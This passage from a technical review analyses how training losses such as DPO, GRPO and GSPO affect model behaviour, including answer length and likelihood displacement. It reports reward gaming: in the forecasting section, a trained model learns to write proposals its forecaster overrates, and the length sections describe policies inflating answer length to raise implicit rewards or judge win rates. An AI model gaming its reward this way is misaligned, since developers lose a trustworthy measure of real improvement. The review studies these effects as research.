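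It isn't clear how LRML recovers. Perhaps the pairs share parameters, so updates that lower ρ on most pairs raise it on a few. Once a pair gets past the hump, LRML raises its ρ more strongly than DPO would, and that may raise ρ on other pairs too. Lu and colleagues suggest that the hump may help by acting as a curriculum or by adding randomness. They also suggest that the region between the minimum and the hump catches pairs with unreliable labels. In an experiment on film reviews, the two responses in such pairs did differ less in sentiment than those in other pairs. But similar responses are hard to separate under any loss, so you would expect them near ρ = 0 anyway.

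PADLL's loss also rises as ρ crosses zero, because the weight doubles from 0.45 to 0.9. Whether such a rise affects the gradient depends on how the code implements it. PADLL uses a yes-or-no comparison, which automatic differentiation treats as having zero slope, while LRML uses a smooth gate, which the gradient passes through. If the program treated LRML's gate as a constant when computing the gradient, the slope at zero would be −0.75, the same as CELL's.

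The film-review experiment also varied β. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, much older model, to continue reviews positively, and a separate classifier scored the results. At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, LRML got higher rewards than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. At 0.01, the model trained with LRML got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked, then the model collapsed and produced invalid numbers.

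The formula may explain these failures. The hump is at ρ = 0.072/β, so lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01 moves it from 1.44 to 7.2 and moves the local minimum from −2.37 to −11.9. A pair then has to move much further before the loss pushes it in the right direction. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that the run at 0.01 was stuck in this minimum. They suspect that large gradients around the hump caused the failures at high β, and they propose limiting the gradient's size. Both ideas are plausible, but you couldn't predict from the formula alone that 0.025 would work and 0.01 wouldn't.

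Changing β also meant changing the loss. GPT-4's original code applies the gate to ρ. Lu and colleagues introduced τ and applied the gate to βρ/τ so that β would work as intended at values other than 0.05, the only value in the search. The two versions of LRML agree at β = 0.05. In the original code, the slope at zero with respect to ρ is 0.077 − 0.75β, which turns negative once β exceeds about 0.1, so at β = 2.5 the two versions initially push ρ in opposite directions.

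### Sixty-three changes to GRPO

POISE, Xia and colleagues' search for better versions of GRPO, is more recent and more elaborate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote each proposal to improve on an earlier variant, called its parent. Training used 5,000 mathematics problems and groups of 8 answers. The overall score is a weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks.

Plain GRPO scored 47.8. Of the 63 variants in the main search, 24 scored higher, one scored the same and 38 scored lower, the worst at 14.1. These counts don't directly measure how often the predicted improvement over a variant's parent occurred, because the parent was often another variant rather than plain GRPO. The paper traces three lines of descent in detail, and in these the score rose at five steps and fell at four.

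BN-GRPO was one of the losses that scored lower than their parents. Its rationale was that GRPO amplifies noise in groups where nearly every answer fails, because it divides by each group's standard deviation. BN-GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. Xia and colleagues report that training was stable, as intended, but the overall score was 44.2, down from the parent's 48.1.

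They attribute the result to BN-GRPO weakening the signal from rare successes. You can see this weakening in the formula. Suppose the standard deviation over the batch is 0.4. If one answer in a group of eight is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and BN-GRPO gives it 2.19. If four are right, GRPO gives each an advantage of 1 and BN-GRPO gives each 1.25. So a reader could have worked out from the formula which problems would count for less. Whether that would outweigh the added stability was a separate question, which the rationale got wrong.

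The next variant, AV-GRPO, raised the score to 50.9. Its stated innovation was to replace the "empirical" standard deviation with an "analytic" one, so that rare successes produce stronger updates:

```
GRPO:     σ² = mean((R − μ)²) + ε
AV-GRPO:  σ² = mean(R²) − μ²,  with σ no smaller than a fixed floor
```

Here μ is the mean reward in the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Expanding the square gives mean((R − μ)²) = mean(R²) − 2μ·μ + μ² = mean(R²) − μ², so the two formulas for σ are the same apart from ε and the floor. With one right answer in eight, both give σ = 0.331 and an advantage of 2.65 for the right answer. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller, whether successes are rare or common.

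Unlike BN-GRPO, AV-GRPO goes back to scaling each group separately. GRPO does this too, so the change can't explain why AV-GRPO beat GRPO. The floor could matter in groups whose rewards barely differ, but if rewards are only 0 or 1 and the floor is below 0.33, it never affects an advantage. AV-GRPO also penalized badly formatted answers more strictly and put less weight on entropy. Xia and colleagues attribute the gain to the combined changes rather than to the new scaling alone.

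Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight this division gives to hard questions as a bias, while the AV-GRPO rationale presents it as an advantage. Both describe the term correctly but disagree about whether it is desirable, and we can't determine that from the formula.

VM-AV-GRPO, the best variant at 52.5, had a more substantial rationale. If badly formatted answers get negative rewards, they can pull the group's mean below the reward of a well-formatted wrong answer. Suppose a group has one right answer with reward 1, four wrong ones with reward 0 and three badly formatted ones with reward −1. The mean is −0.25, so the four wrong answers get a positive advantage. VM-AV-GRPO avoids this by computing its statistics from the well-formatted answers only.

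VM-AV-GRPO also smooths the success rate, as if each group contained a few extra right and wrong answers. With one extra of each, for example, a lone right answer among eight has an advantage of 2 instead of 2.65. This weakens the signal from rare successes, contrary to the reason given for AV-GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, while the smoothed version, with the same extra answers, gives each −0.33. VM-AV-GRPO therefore makes changes that its name doesn't describe, and any of them might have produced the gain.

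The gains might also be due to chance. Xia and colleagues define their goal as average performance over the randomness of training, but they report one score per variant and mention no repeated runs with different random seeds. A large part of that score comes from AIME24 and AIME25, two competition papers of 30 problems each. A problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. One AIME25 problem is therefore worth 3.3 points on that benchmark and 0.67 points overall. VM-AV-GRPO solved 13 AIME25 problems and GRPO solved 8, and those five extra problems account for 3.3 points of its 4.6-point overall lead. Of the 24 variants that beat GRPO, 11 did so by less than one problem is worth.

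### Asking for shorter answers

A separate branch of the POISE search looked for variants that shorten answers while keeping accuracy, so each rationale at least implied that answers would get shorter. Six of the ten variants shortened answers, and four of those six also beat GRPO's overall score. The best, DACE-GRPO, cut the average length by 29% and scored 51.7. The remaining four of the ten lengthened answers, one of them by 131%. One of these four, PR-GRPO, has the same scores as a variant from the main search, so it may not have been written to shorten answers.

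DCBE-GRPO was the most striking failure. For each right answer of length L it adds this bonus to the advantage, where μ_L is the average length of the right answers in the group:

```
bonus = λ · (fraction of answers that are right)² · (μ_L − L)/μ_L
```

The rationale was to shorten answers steadily without a collapse in accuracy. A right answer that is shorter than average gets a positive bonus, and the squared fraction reduces the pressure on hard problems. This describes the formula accurately, but in training the average answer grew by a third, from 474 words to 631, and the overall score fell from 47.8 to 27.8.

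CAG-GRPO is very similar to DCBE-GRPO, but it worked. It uses the same relative length and squared success rate but removes the positive half of the bonus, so correct answers can be penalized for being long but aren't rewarded for being short. It shortened answers by 15% and scored 49.5. Its rationale was that rewarding very short answers could make length collapse. That wasn't DCBE-GRPO's problem, because its answers became longer.

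Xia and colleagues say that the length term alone doesn't explain the failure, because DCBE-GRPO also included a controller that adjusted entropy during training. The formula suggests why the length term couldn't stop the decline once it began. With one right answer in eight, the squared fraction of right answers is 1/64, and the bonus is zero in any case because that answer's length equals the average. Wrong answers never get a bonus. So whatever first damaged accuracy, the pressure towards short answers would have faded as accuracy fell.

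### Retuning the constants

Rationales usually explain the structure of a loss but give little reason for the numbers in it. GPT-4 gave a reason for subtracting a margin but not for setting it to 0.1, and at that value the margin had almost no effect.

Sygkounas and colleagues retuned the constants of their best rules after ten generations of search, because a badly chosen constant can make a good rule perform poorly. They trained each rule with sets of values sampled from ranges that a language model had proposed, and kept the best set. In effect, they relied on the language model for reasonable ranges and on training to find the values.

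After this tuning, the two selected rules were competitive with standard methods but not consistently better. On a swimming task, one reached a return of 248, compared with 95 for PPO. On a two-legged walking task, it reached 1,604, compared with 4,595 for SAC, another standard algorithm. The rule was tested with constants chosen for each task, so these figures don't measure how well it would have done as the language model first wrote it.

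Sygkounas and colleagues also tested a plausible improvement to that rule. Because it plans only a few steps ahead, they added a learned estimate of later rewards, a standard component in reinforcement learning. The best returns fell on all three tasks they report, including from 241 to 195 on a lunar-landing task, though they varied less between runs. They concluded that the missing estimate had not been holding the rule back, although someone reading the rule could easily have assumed that it was.

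### Forecasts by newer language models

Newer models than GPT-4 might judge proposals better. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, using pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Each proposal changes the architecture, training objective or optimizer of a small model. A program implements the proposal and trains the model from scratch. The result is how much the model improves on a reference recipe in validation loss, which is the loss on text held back from training.

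When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had no records of earlier experiments, 52.5% of its proposals did worse than the reference recipe on models that write text from left to right. With 300 records in its prompt, this fell to 29.6%. But the records helped much less when they came from other model families, raising the average gain on an unfamiliar family only from 20.2 to 21.6 thousandths of a bit per byte. This suggests that the model relied a good deal on what had worked in similar settings.

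Lin and colleagues also used GPT-6 Sol as a forecaster. It read a proposal and up to a few hundred experimental records, then predicted the gain. They used these predictions as rewards to train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to write better proposals. To check the forecasts, they ran four proposals for each test case and counted how often GPT-6 Sol had ranked a pair in the right order. It did so 61–69% of the time at the checkpoints they measured, compared with 50% for guessing.

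This accuracy depended on regularly adding new results. At intervals during training, Lin and colleagues ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the outcomes to its records. When they left the original 100 records unchanged, its accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing, because the smaller model had learned to write proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that one change to an optimizer would produce a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 on a normalized scale, but the true result was a loss of 1.46. That change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for that model family when the records were fixed, but fell to 8% when they were updated.

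POISE may have a milder form of the same problem. It trains only the proposal that the language model ranks first, and the top of any ranking tends to include the proposals that the ranker overestimated most. A model that is moderately accurate across all proposals can therefore be much less reliable about the ones it ranks highest, which are the ones people train.

The forecasts in this experiment are about validation loss, which is easier to measure than a chat model's behaviour and closer to what training directly lowers. Lin and colleagues leave the later stages of training, which include DPO and GRPO, to future work.

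## Can length growth be read from the loss?

Length is a convenient test of how much a reader can predict from the code, because tokens are easy to count and terms that depend on length are easy to search for. GRPO's code has such a term, the division by the response length |o_i|, and DPO's has none, yet models trained with either loss have often ended up writing longer answers. Researchers call this length exploitation when answers grow because length raises the training signal, without a matching gain in quality.

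### DPO: growth without a length term

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two public sets of human preferences, one of conversations with an assistant and the other of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue set and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summary set. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data, although someone who knew the dataset averages might have expected answers to grow by only a few tokens.

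Smaller values of β gave longer answers. A reader could have predicted this, since a smaller β ties the policy less tightly to the reference model. But Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and the KL divergence from the reference model, so length isn't just a measure of how far the policy has moved.

Their remedy starts from the older goal that DPO's derivation uses, reward minus a KL penalty, and also subtracts α for every token of the answer. The same algebra then gives a DPO loss with one extra term:

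```
loss = log(1 + exp(−[ βρ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ]))
```

For the dialogue set, α was 0.01. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the bracket starts at 1 instead of 0, and the slope of the loss weakens from −0.50 to −0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the slope strengthens to −0.73. For a pair with the average gap of 3.9 tokens, the slope hardly changes (−0.49), so the term mostly affects pairs whose lengths differ greatly.

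With this penalty term, the models wrote answers only mildly longer than those of the starting model. Their win rate against the preferred answers in the data, judged by GPT-4, rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Park and colleagues also found that, at equal answer length, models trained with a low β plus the penalty won more often than models trained with a high β, by almost 20% for dialogue and almost 15% for summaries.

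In one of their runs, with β = 0.1 on the dialogue set, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within a tenth of the first pass over the data. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising through the rest of the two passes. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily and finished higher, with answers almost half as long.

### Two accounts of where the length comes from

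In older methods, a separate reward model scores text that the policy has written, and its scores can be badly wrong on text unlike its training data. DPO has no separate reward model and never scores new text during training, but Park and colleagues argue that it suffers from the same problem. Any DPO policy defines an implicit reward for a response, β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]. They computed this reward for the answers in the dataset and found little or no relation with length. On answers written by the trained policy, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward. They conclude that the implicit reward favours length only outside the training data, and that the policy exploits this.

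The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the 30–46% would probably appear for any policy that had moved away from its reference model. The average of log π − log π_ref over tokens sampled from the policy is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. An answer sampled from the policy therefore tends to gain implicit reward with every token, whatever the policy has learned about length. This doesn't apply to the answers in the dataset, which don't come from the trained policy.

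*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024, not the Lu group that searched for losses with GPT-4) attributes the problem to the formula. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so ρ is a difference between two sums that usually have different numbers of terms. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.01. If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50, then ρ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though the increase per token is the same. The paper calls this an overestimated reward. If the lengths are swapped, ρ is −0.5 and the reward is underestimated. The paper's method, SamPO, randomly picks the same number of tokens from each response before summing, which makes ρ zero on average in both cases.

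A reader can see the sum in the loss before anyone trains a model, but it is harder to tell whether the sum will make responses longer or shorter. In the example, ρ changes sign if training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.01, and likelihood displacement often makes both responses less probable. Lu, Li and colleagues also say that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient. A longer response does add more terms to the gradient, but DPO's slope shrinks as ρ grows, so those pairs get a smaller weight. A careful reader could have warned that DPO's behaviour would depend on the lengths in the data, but would have struggled to predict that answers would double in length.

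To test their account, they took two subsets of about 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-13B, on each. It averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks when the preferred answers were longer and 40.6 when they were shorter. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the scores were 37.9 and 6.0. SamPO raised the 40.6 average to 49.7, which is good evidence that the summing matters when the preferred answers are short. It barely changed the 51.0, which became 50.8, although by their account the rewards on those pairs were distorted too.

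They also measured the length of answers, in tokens, for three starting models:

| Starting model and data | Before | DPO | DPO with Park and colleagues' term | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | – | 250 | 246 | 113 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | – | 54 | 47 | 70 |
| Tulu2-13B, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 250 | 339 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 |

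SamPO more than halved the length of the dialogue answers but made the summaries 29% longer than DPO's. If summing over tokens always lengthened answers, removing its effect should have shortened both. The explicit penalty hardly changed the length of the dialogue answers here, although it worked well on the same dataset and model in Park and colleagues' own runs. DPO itself lengthened Tulu2's answers by 42% but left the length of Llama3's almost unchanged. Lu, Li and colleagues suggest that Llama3 was stable because its developers had already trained it extensively on preferences.

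Averaging over tokens also removes the effect of summing, but it can make responses too short. A model trained with SimPO, a related loss that uses each response's average log-probability and no reference model, gave dialogue answers of only 15 tokens. In one example, it answered "Sure!" where the preferred response in the data offered to send some links.

### What GRPO's division by length does

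GRPO looks easier to predict, since the term is there to read. If two of eight answers are right, the advantages are the same as in the earlier group with one right answer in four. The division by length then gives these weights:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

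A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, which favors longer answers. But a right answer of 1,000 tokens also gets only a tenth of the encouragement per token, which favors shorter ones.

A toy model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the model stops at each token with probability p, so that its answers average 1/p tokens. An answer of L tokens contains one decision to stop and L − 1 decisions to go on. If you raise the logit for stopping slightly, the log-probability of that answer changes at a rate of 1 − pL. Multiplying by the answer's weight gives its push towards stopping:

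```
without division by length:   A · (1 − pL)
with division by length:      A · (1/L − p)
```

Suppose half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones have 100 tokens, and the rest have 1,000. The average is 550, so p = 1/550. Without the division, the short and long answers cancel within each group, but with it the short answers outweigh the long ones. The two right answers then push towards stopping with a combined strength of 0.0128, and the six wrong answers push against it with the same combined strength.

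If the toy model has the same tendency to stop in every answer, the pushes toward longer and shorter answers cancel, and length doesn't change. If that tendency can differ somewhat between answers that are going wrong and those that are going right, wrong answers can get longer and right answers shorter in the same proportion. The average length then rises when six of eight answers are wrong and falls when six of eight are right. A real network's decision to stop depends on everything it has written so far, so the toy model can't give realistic amounts.

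The spread of lengths matters as well as the success rate. If every answer to a prompt had the same length, dividing by length would only rescale the gradient for that prompt. If the lengths in the example were 300 and 800 instead of 100 and 1,000, the average would be the same, but the push would fall to about an eighth of its size.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found a difference of this kind between two starting models. They measured the spread among answers to the same prompt by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only learned to continue text, and 0.45 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. They then trained both models with the same GRPO loss. The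 first model's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones and its training was unstable, while the second model trained stably.

### Taking the division out

Liu and colleagues, who had attributed the growth in answer length to the division, tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, with and without it. They call the version without the division Dr. GRPO. Both runs used questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

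In both runs, answers became longer as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, answers stopped growing under Dr. GRPO but kept growing under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy did not drop. A second comparison, on a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical training, showed the same pattern. This fits the prediction about wrong answers well, but the growth that still occurred under Dr. GRPO must have another cause, perhaps that longer answers were more often right.

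Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight GPUs. The model reached 43.3% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, so removing the division at least doesn't prevent a strong result.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. This second change gives less weight to very hard questions, which may well get long answers, so it could also have shortened answers.

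Several other teams had seen answers lengthen under PPO, but their results may not be independent evidence that the growth reflected better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that five open-source PPO programs, including two from those teams, divide by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a window of the same size, so averaging over its tokens divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same averaging introduces the bias. They correct this by dividing by a fixed number, such as the maximum length.

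Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers to each update roughly balance. They say that it matters much more in group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO designed to make training more stable. GSPO computes one ratio for a whole response instead of one for each token:

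```
s_i       = ( π(o_i) / π_old(o_i) )^(1/|o_i|)
objective = (1/G) Σ_i min( s_i·A_i, clip(s_i, 1−ε_low, 1+ε_high)·A_i )
```

s_i is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The objective doesn't appear to divide a response's contribution by its length, but the length is still there in the exponent. When you differentiate s_i, the exponent comes down as a factor of 1/|o_i|, and each token gets the same weighting as in GRPO. A reader who only looks for a division in front of the sum would miss it.

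The difference comes from clipping, because GRPO clips single tokens while GSPO keeps or drops a whole response. Liu, Yin and colleagues set ε_low to 0.002 and ε_high to 0.0025. A right answer whose tokens have become 0.22% more probable on average is therefore within the upper limit and still contributes to the gradient, while a wrong answer whose tokens have become 0.22% less probable is past the lower limit and contributes nothing. As a result, GSPO drops more wrong answers than right ones. In the toy model, this removes part of the push towards longer answers and leaves the push towards shorter ones.

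They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with GRPO and GSPO, keeping everything else the same. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. Their own loss, LUSPO, stopped this collapse in length by multiplying each response's term by |o_i| to cancel the hidden division. Two text models trained on mathematics also gave longer answers on the validation set with LUSPO than with GSPO, at 3,940 tokens against 2,611 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11,014 against 6,757 for Qwen3-30B.

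Answers became shorter when Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, but longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues removed it from GSPO. Both results make sense once you know which answers dominate the update. Without knowing that, someone who had read only the first paper would probably have expected answers to become shorter in the second case too.

There is less evidence that the bias is minor in GRPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues didn't train GRPO without the division, and the balance they describe depends on the success rate and how much answer lengths vary. The instability Nohara and colleagues saw with Qwen3-1.7B-Base suggests the effect can be large in GRPO too.

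*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) computed GRPO's advantages as usual but then updated some models only on wrong answers and others only on right ones. GRPO's division by answer length should make the models trained on wrong answers write longer answers than those trained on right ones. On AIME 2024, reducing the answer limit from 32,768 tokens to 8,192 lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 5.3 points if it had learned only from wrong answers and by 3.8 points if it had learned only from right ones. This fits the prediction, although lost points are an indirect measure of length.

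But the limit had already lowered the same model's score by 9.6 points before any of this training. Learning from wrong answers alone seems to have shortened the model's answers, probably because training also cut them off at 8,192 tokens. An answer that is cut off has no final result to check, so it counts as wrong, and the model learns to avoid very long answers. That pressure comes from a setting outside the loss, and here it was apparently stronger than the effect of dividing by length.

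### Length changes that the loss term does not explain

Liu, Yin and colleagues reversed the trend under GSPO by changing the training questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K, a set of science questions with charts and diagrams, the length of its answers collapsed. When they added competition mathematics problems, answers grew. They attribute this to the harder reasoning those problems need. If longer answers to such problems are more often right, any loss that rewards right answers will favour length, with or without a division.

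Batch settings can also reverse the trend. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the usual settings of DAPO, which collects answers to 512 prompts and then makes several updates on batches of 32. Answers became shorter and scores on two benchmarks fell. When they collected answers to 64 prompts and used all of them for a single update, answers grew steadily and scores stayed stable.

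Nohara and colleagues also tried GFPO, a method for keeping answers short. It samples 16 answers to each prompt and trains on only the 8 shortest. The intended effect seems obvious from the description, and the method's inventors had reported shorter answers. But in these runs, two models wrote longer answers with the filter than without it. Nohara and colleagues think this happened because the filter also removes long wrong answers, so training never penalizes them. Like DCBE-GRPO, the loss with a bonus for short right answers, GFPO had the opposite of its intended effect. For a while it seemed to be working, because the logging code computed the average length after the filter had removed the longest answers.

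A reader who sees that a loss divides by response length can predict fairly reliably that wrong answers will become longer relative to right ones. With a rough idea of the success rate and of which answers the clipping removes, the reader can also guess whether the division pushes the average length up or down. The reader can't predict by how much, because that depends on how much the lengths vary at the start. The average may even move in the opposite direction if the questions, the length limit or the batch settings push harder that way.

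### Are longer answers better?

Whether any of this growth is exploitation depends on how much the extra tokens improve the answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined the idea that R1-Zero's longer answers showed deeper reasoning by looking for passages in which a model reflects on its own work. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already wrote a decent number of them before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

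Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) go further in *RL in Name Only?*, arguing that training with GRPO amounts to supervised training on the model's own answers, weighted by whether they are right. They report that a supervised version does about as well on two sets of problems. They also argue that GRPO's uniform credit for every token, together with the division by length, explains the growth in length better than improved reasoning does. In the toy model, uniform credit alone lengthens answers only when right answers are longer than wrong ones, so their explanation depends heavily on the division by length.

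Liu, Yin and colleagues regard longer answers as a sign of greater ability, because they let the model explore more ways of solving a problem. Their results on text give this some support, since LUSPO produced longer answers than GSPO and scored higher on average, by 4.0 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 12.0 points with Qwen3-30B. But LUSPO also changes how much each answer counts in training, so the gains may not come from the length.

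Their results with images, by contrast, show that a large change in answer length need not change accuracy much. After the run in which its answers collapsed in length, the GSPO model averaged 43.6 on six benchmarks, only 0.4 points below the GRPO model, whose answers had grown longer. GSPO again averaged 43.6 after the run with the added mathematics problems, in which its answers also grew longer. The training data differed between the two GSPO runs, so this isn't a clean comparison.

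Nohara and colleagues studied the question most directly. They trained three models on mathematics with length penalties of varying strength, producing families of policies that differed mainly in answer length. They also trained one of the models to write code. In most cases accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% with answers of over 12,000. The decline remained when the test allowed longer answers, so running out of space didn't cause it. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics benchmarks, two of the models kept improving up to the longest answers tested.

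They then found that the most common answer to each problem over many attempts kept getting more accurate with length, even where single attempts got less accurate. Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each. With short answers, it solves the first problem nine times and the second once, and it usually gives the same wrong answer to the second. It is right in 50% of attempts, and its most common answer is right only for the first problem. With longer answers, it solves the problems five times and four times, and its mistakes are all different. It is right in 45% of attempts, but its most common answer is right for both problems. The same growth in length can therefore help someone who takes a majority vote over many attempts while hurting someone who asks once.

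For chat models, the score can depend on length. Park and colleagues cite earlier work that compared the answers of 13-billion-parameter models with those of an older OpenAI model. In that work, GPT-4's preference for a model's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in them. Park and colleagues suspect that this bias explains why ordinary DPO reached its best win rate so early in training, when it had done little except make answers longer. If so, a developer who followed the win rate would have counted the extra length as an improvement. A reader can't tell from DPO's formula or GRPO's division by length whether longer answers will be more accurate, because that depends on the problems, on how many answers the user samples and, for chat, on who judges them.

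## How the data and the starting model change what the same loss does

Minimizing the DPO loss can also make preferred responses less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. The loss allows this on almost any preference pair, but the data and the starting model determine where it happens and whether it does harm.

### Where the lost probability goes

Take β = 0.1 and a pair whose preferred response starts at a log-probability of −10 and whose rejected response starts at −12. Training moves them to −14 and −30:

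```
before:  ρ = 0                                        loss = log 2 = 0.693
after:   ρ = [−14 − (−10)] − [−30 − (−12)] = 14       loss = log(1 + exp(−1.4)) = 0.220
```

The loss has fallen by two thirds, but the preferred response is now exp(4) ≈ 55 times less likely than before. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must have gained. The two responses started with only about 0.005% of the probability between them, so the drop in their probability alone could hardly change how the model behaves. But the same parameter changes also affect many other responses, which may have much more probability to gain or lose.

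Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To see which responses gain, they had models answer with a single token, such as "Yes" or "Never", to show whether they agreed with a statement in the prompt. They first gave three small open models some supervised training on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

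| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
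| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |

The table's largest drop in the preferred token's probability is harmless, because Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes" but answered "yes" instead. The bad cases are those where the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, so someone who watched only the preferred token's probability would have worried about the wrong run.

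Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, many examples, long responses, or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues found it even when they trained on one prompt with one-token responses. It still appeared when they skipped the supervised stage or replaced DPO with IPO.

### Scoring pairs before training

Razin and colleagues' theory covers any loss that is a convex function of the difference between the two log-probabilities, which includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. For all of these, the risk depends on how similarly the starting model represents the two responses. The CHES score, introduced earlier, measures this from the model's hidden embeddings, but it simplifies the exact expression, which gives each pair of token positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to 1 after finding that most were positive.

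To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a model on each subset. The probability of the preferred responses rose on the lowest-scoring pairs and fell further as the score increased. This pattern held for every model they tried. An earlier paper had proposed that the number of edits separating the two responses caused the fall, but that number did not predict it.

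They also tested how displacement affects safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held back from training.

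Both models had been refusing so often that more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO therefore mostly trained the models to separate one refusal from another, much like separating "No" from "Never". When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The filter still worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals dropped again when they kept more.

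Nobody could have predicted this failure from the loss code, because the same code worked as intended with better-separated pairs. Counting the pairs in which both responses were refusals would have given a useful warning without requiring any theory.

A fall in the preferred log-probability is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the preferred responses were a random sample from the reference model, the average of log π − log π_ref over them would be minus a KL divergence, so it could never be positive. For example, if the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, their log-probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92, an average fall of 0.22. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier paper that used this kind of argument to conclude that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses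 less likely. That conclusion is too strong, because preferred responses are the winners of their pairs rather than a random sample, and Razin and colleagues' lowest-scoring pairs show that they can become more likely.

### Pushing down responses the model would not write

Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect suggests that a pair is also risky when its rejected response is already very unlikely. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, pushing down the third response also reduced the second's probability by more than half. If the same step pushes down the first response instead, the other two both become more likely, and the probabilities become 0.882, 0.107 and 0.011.

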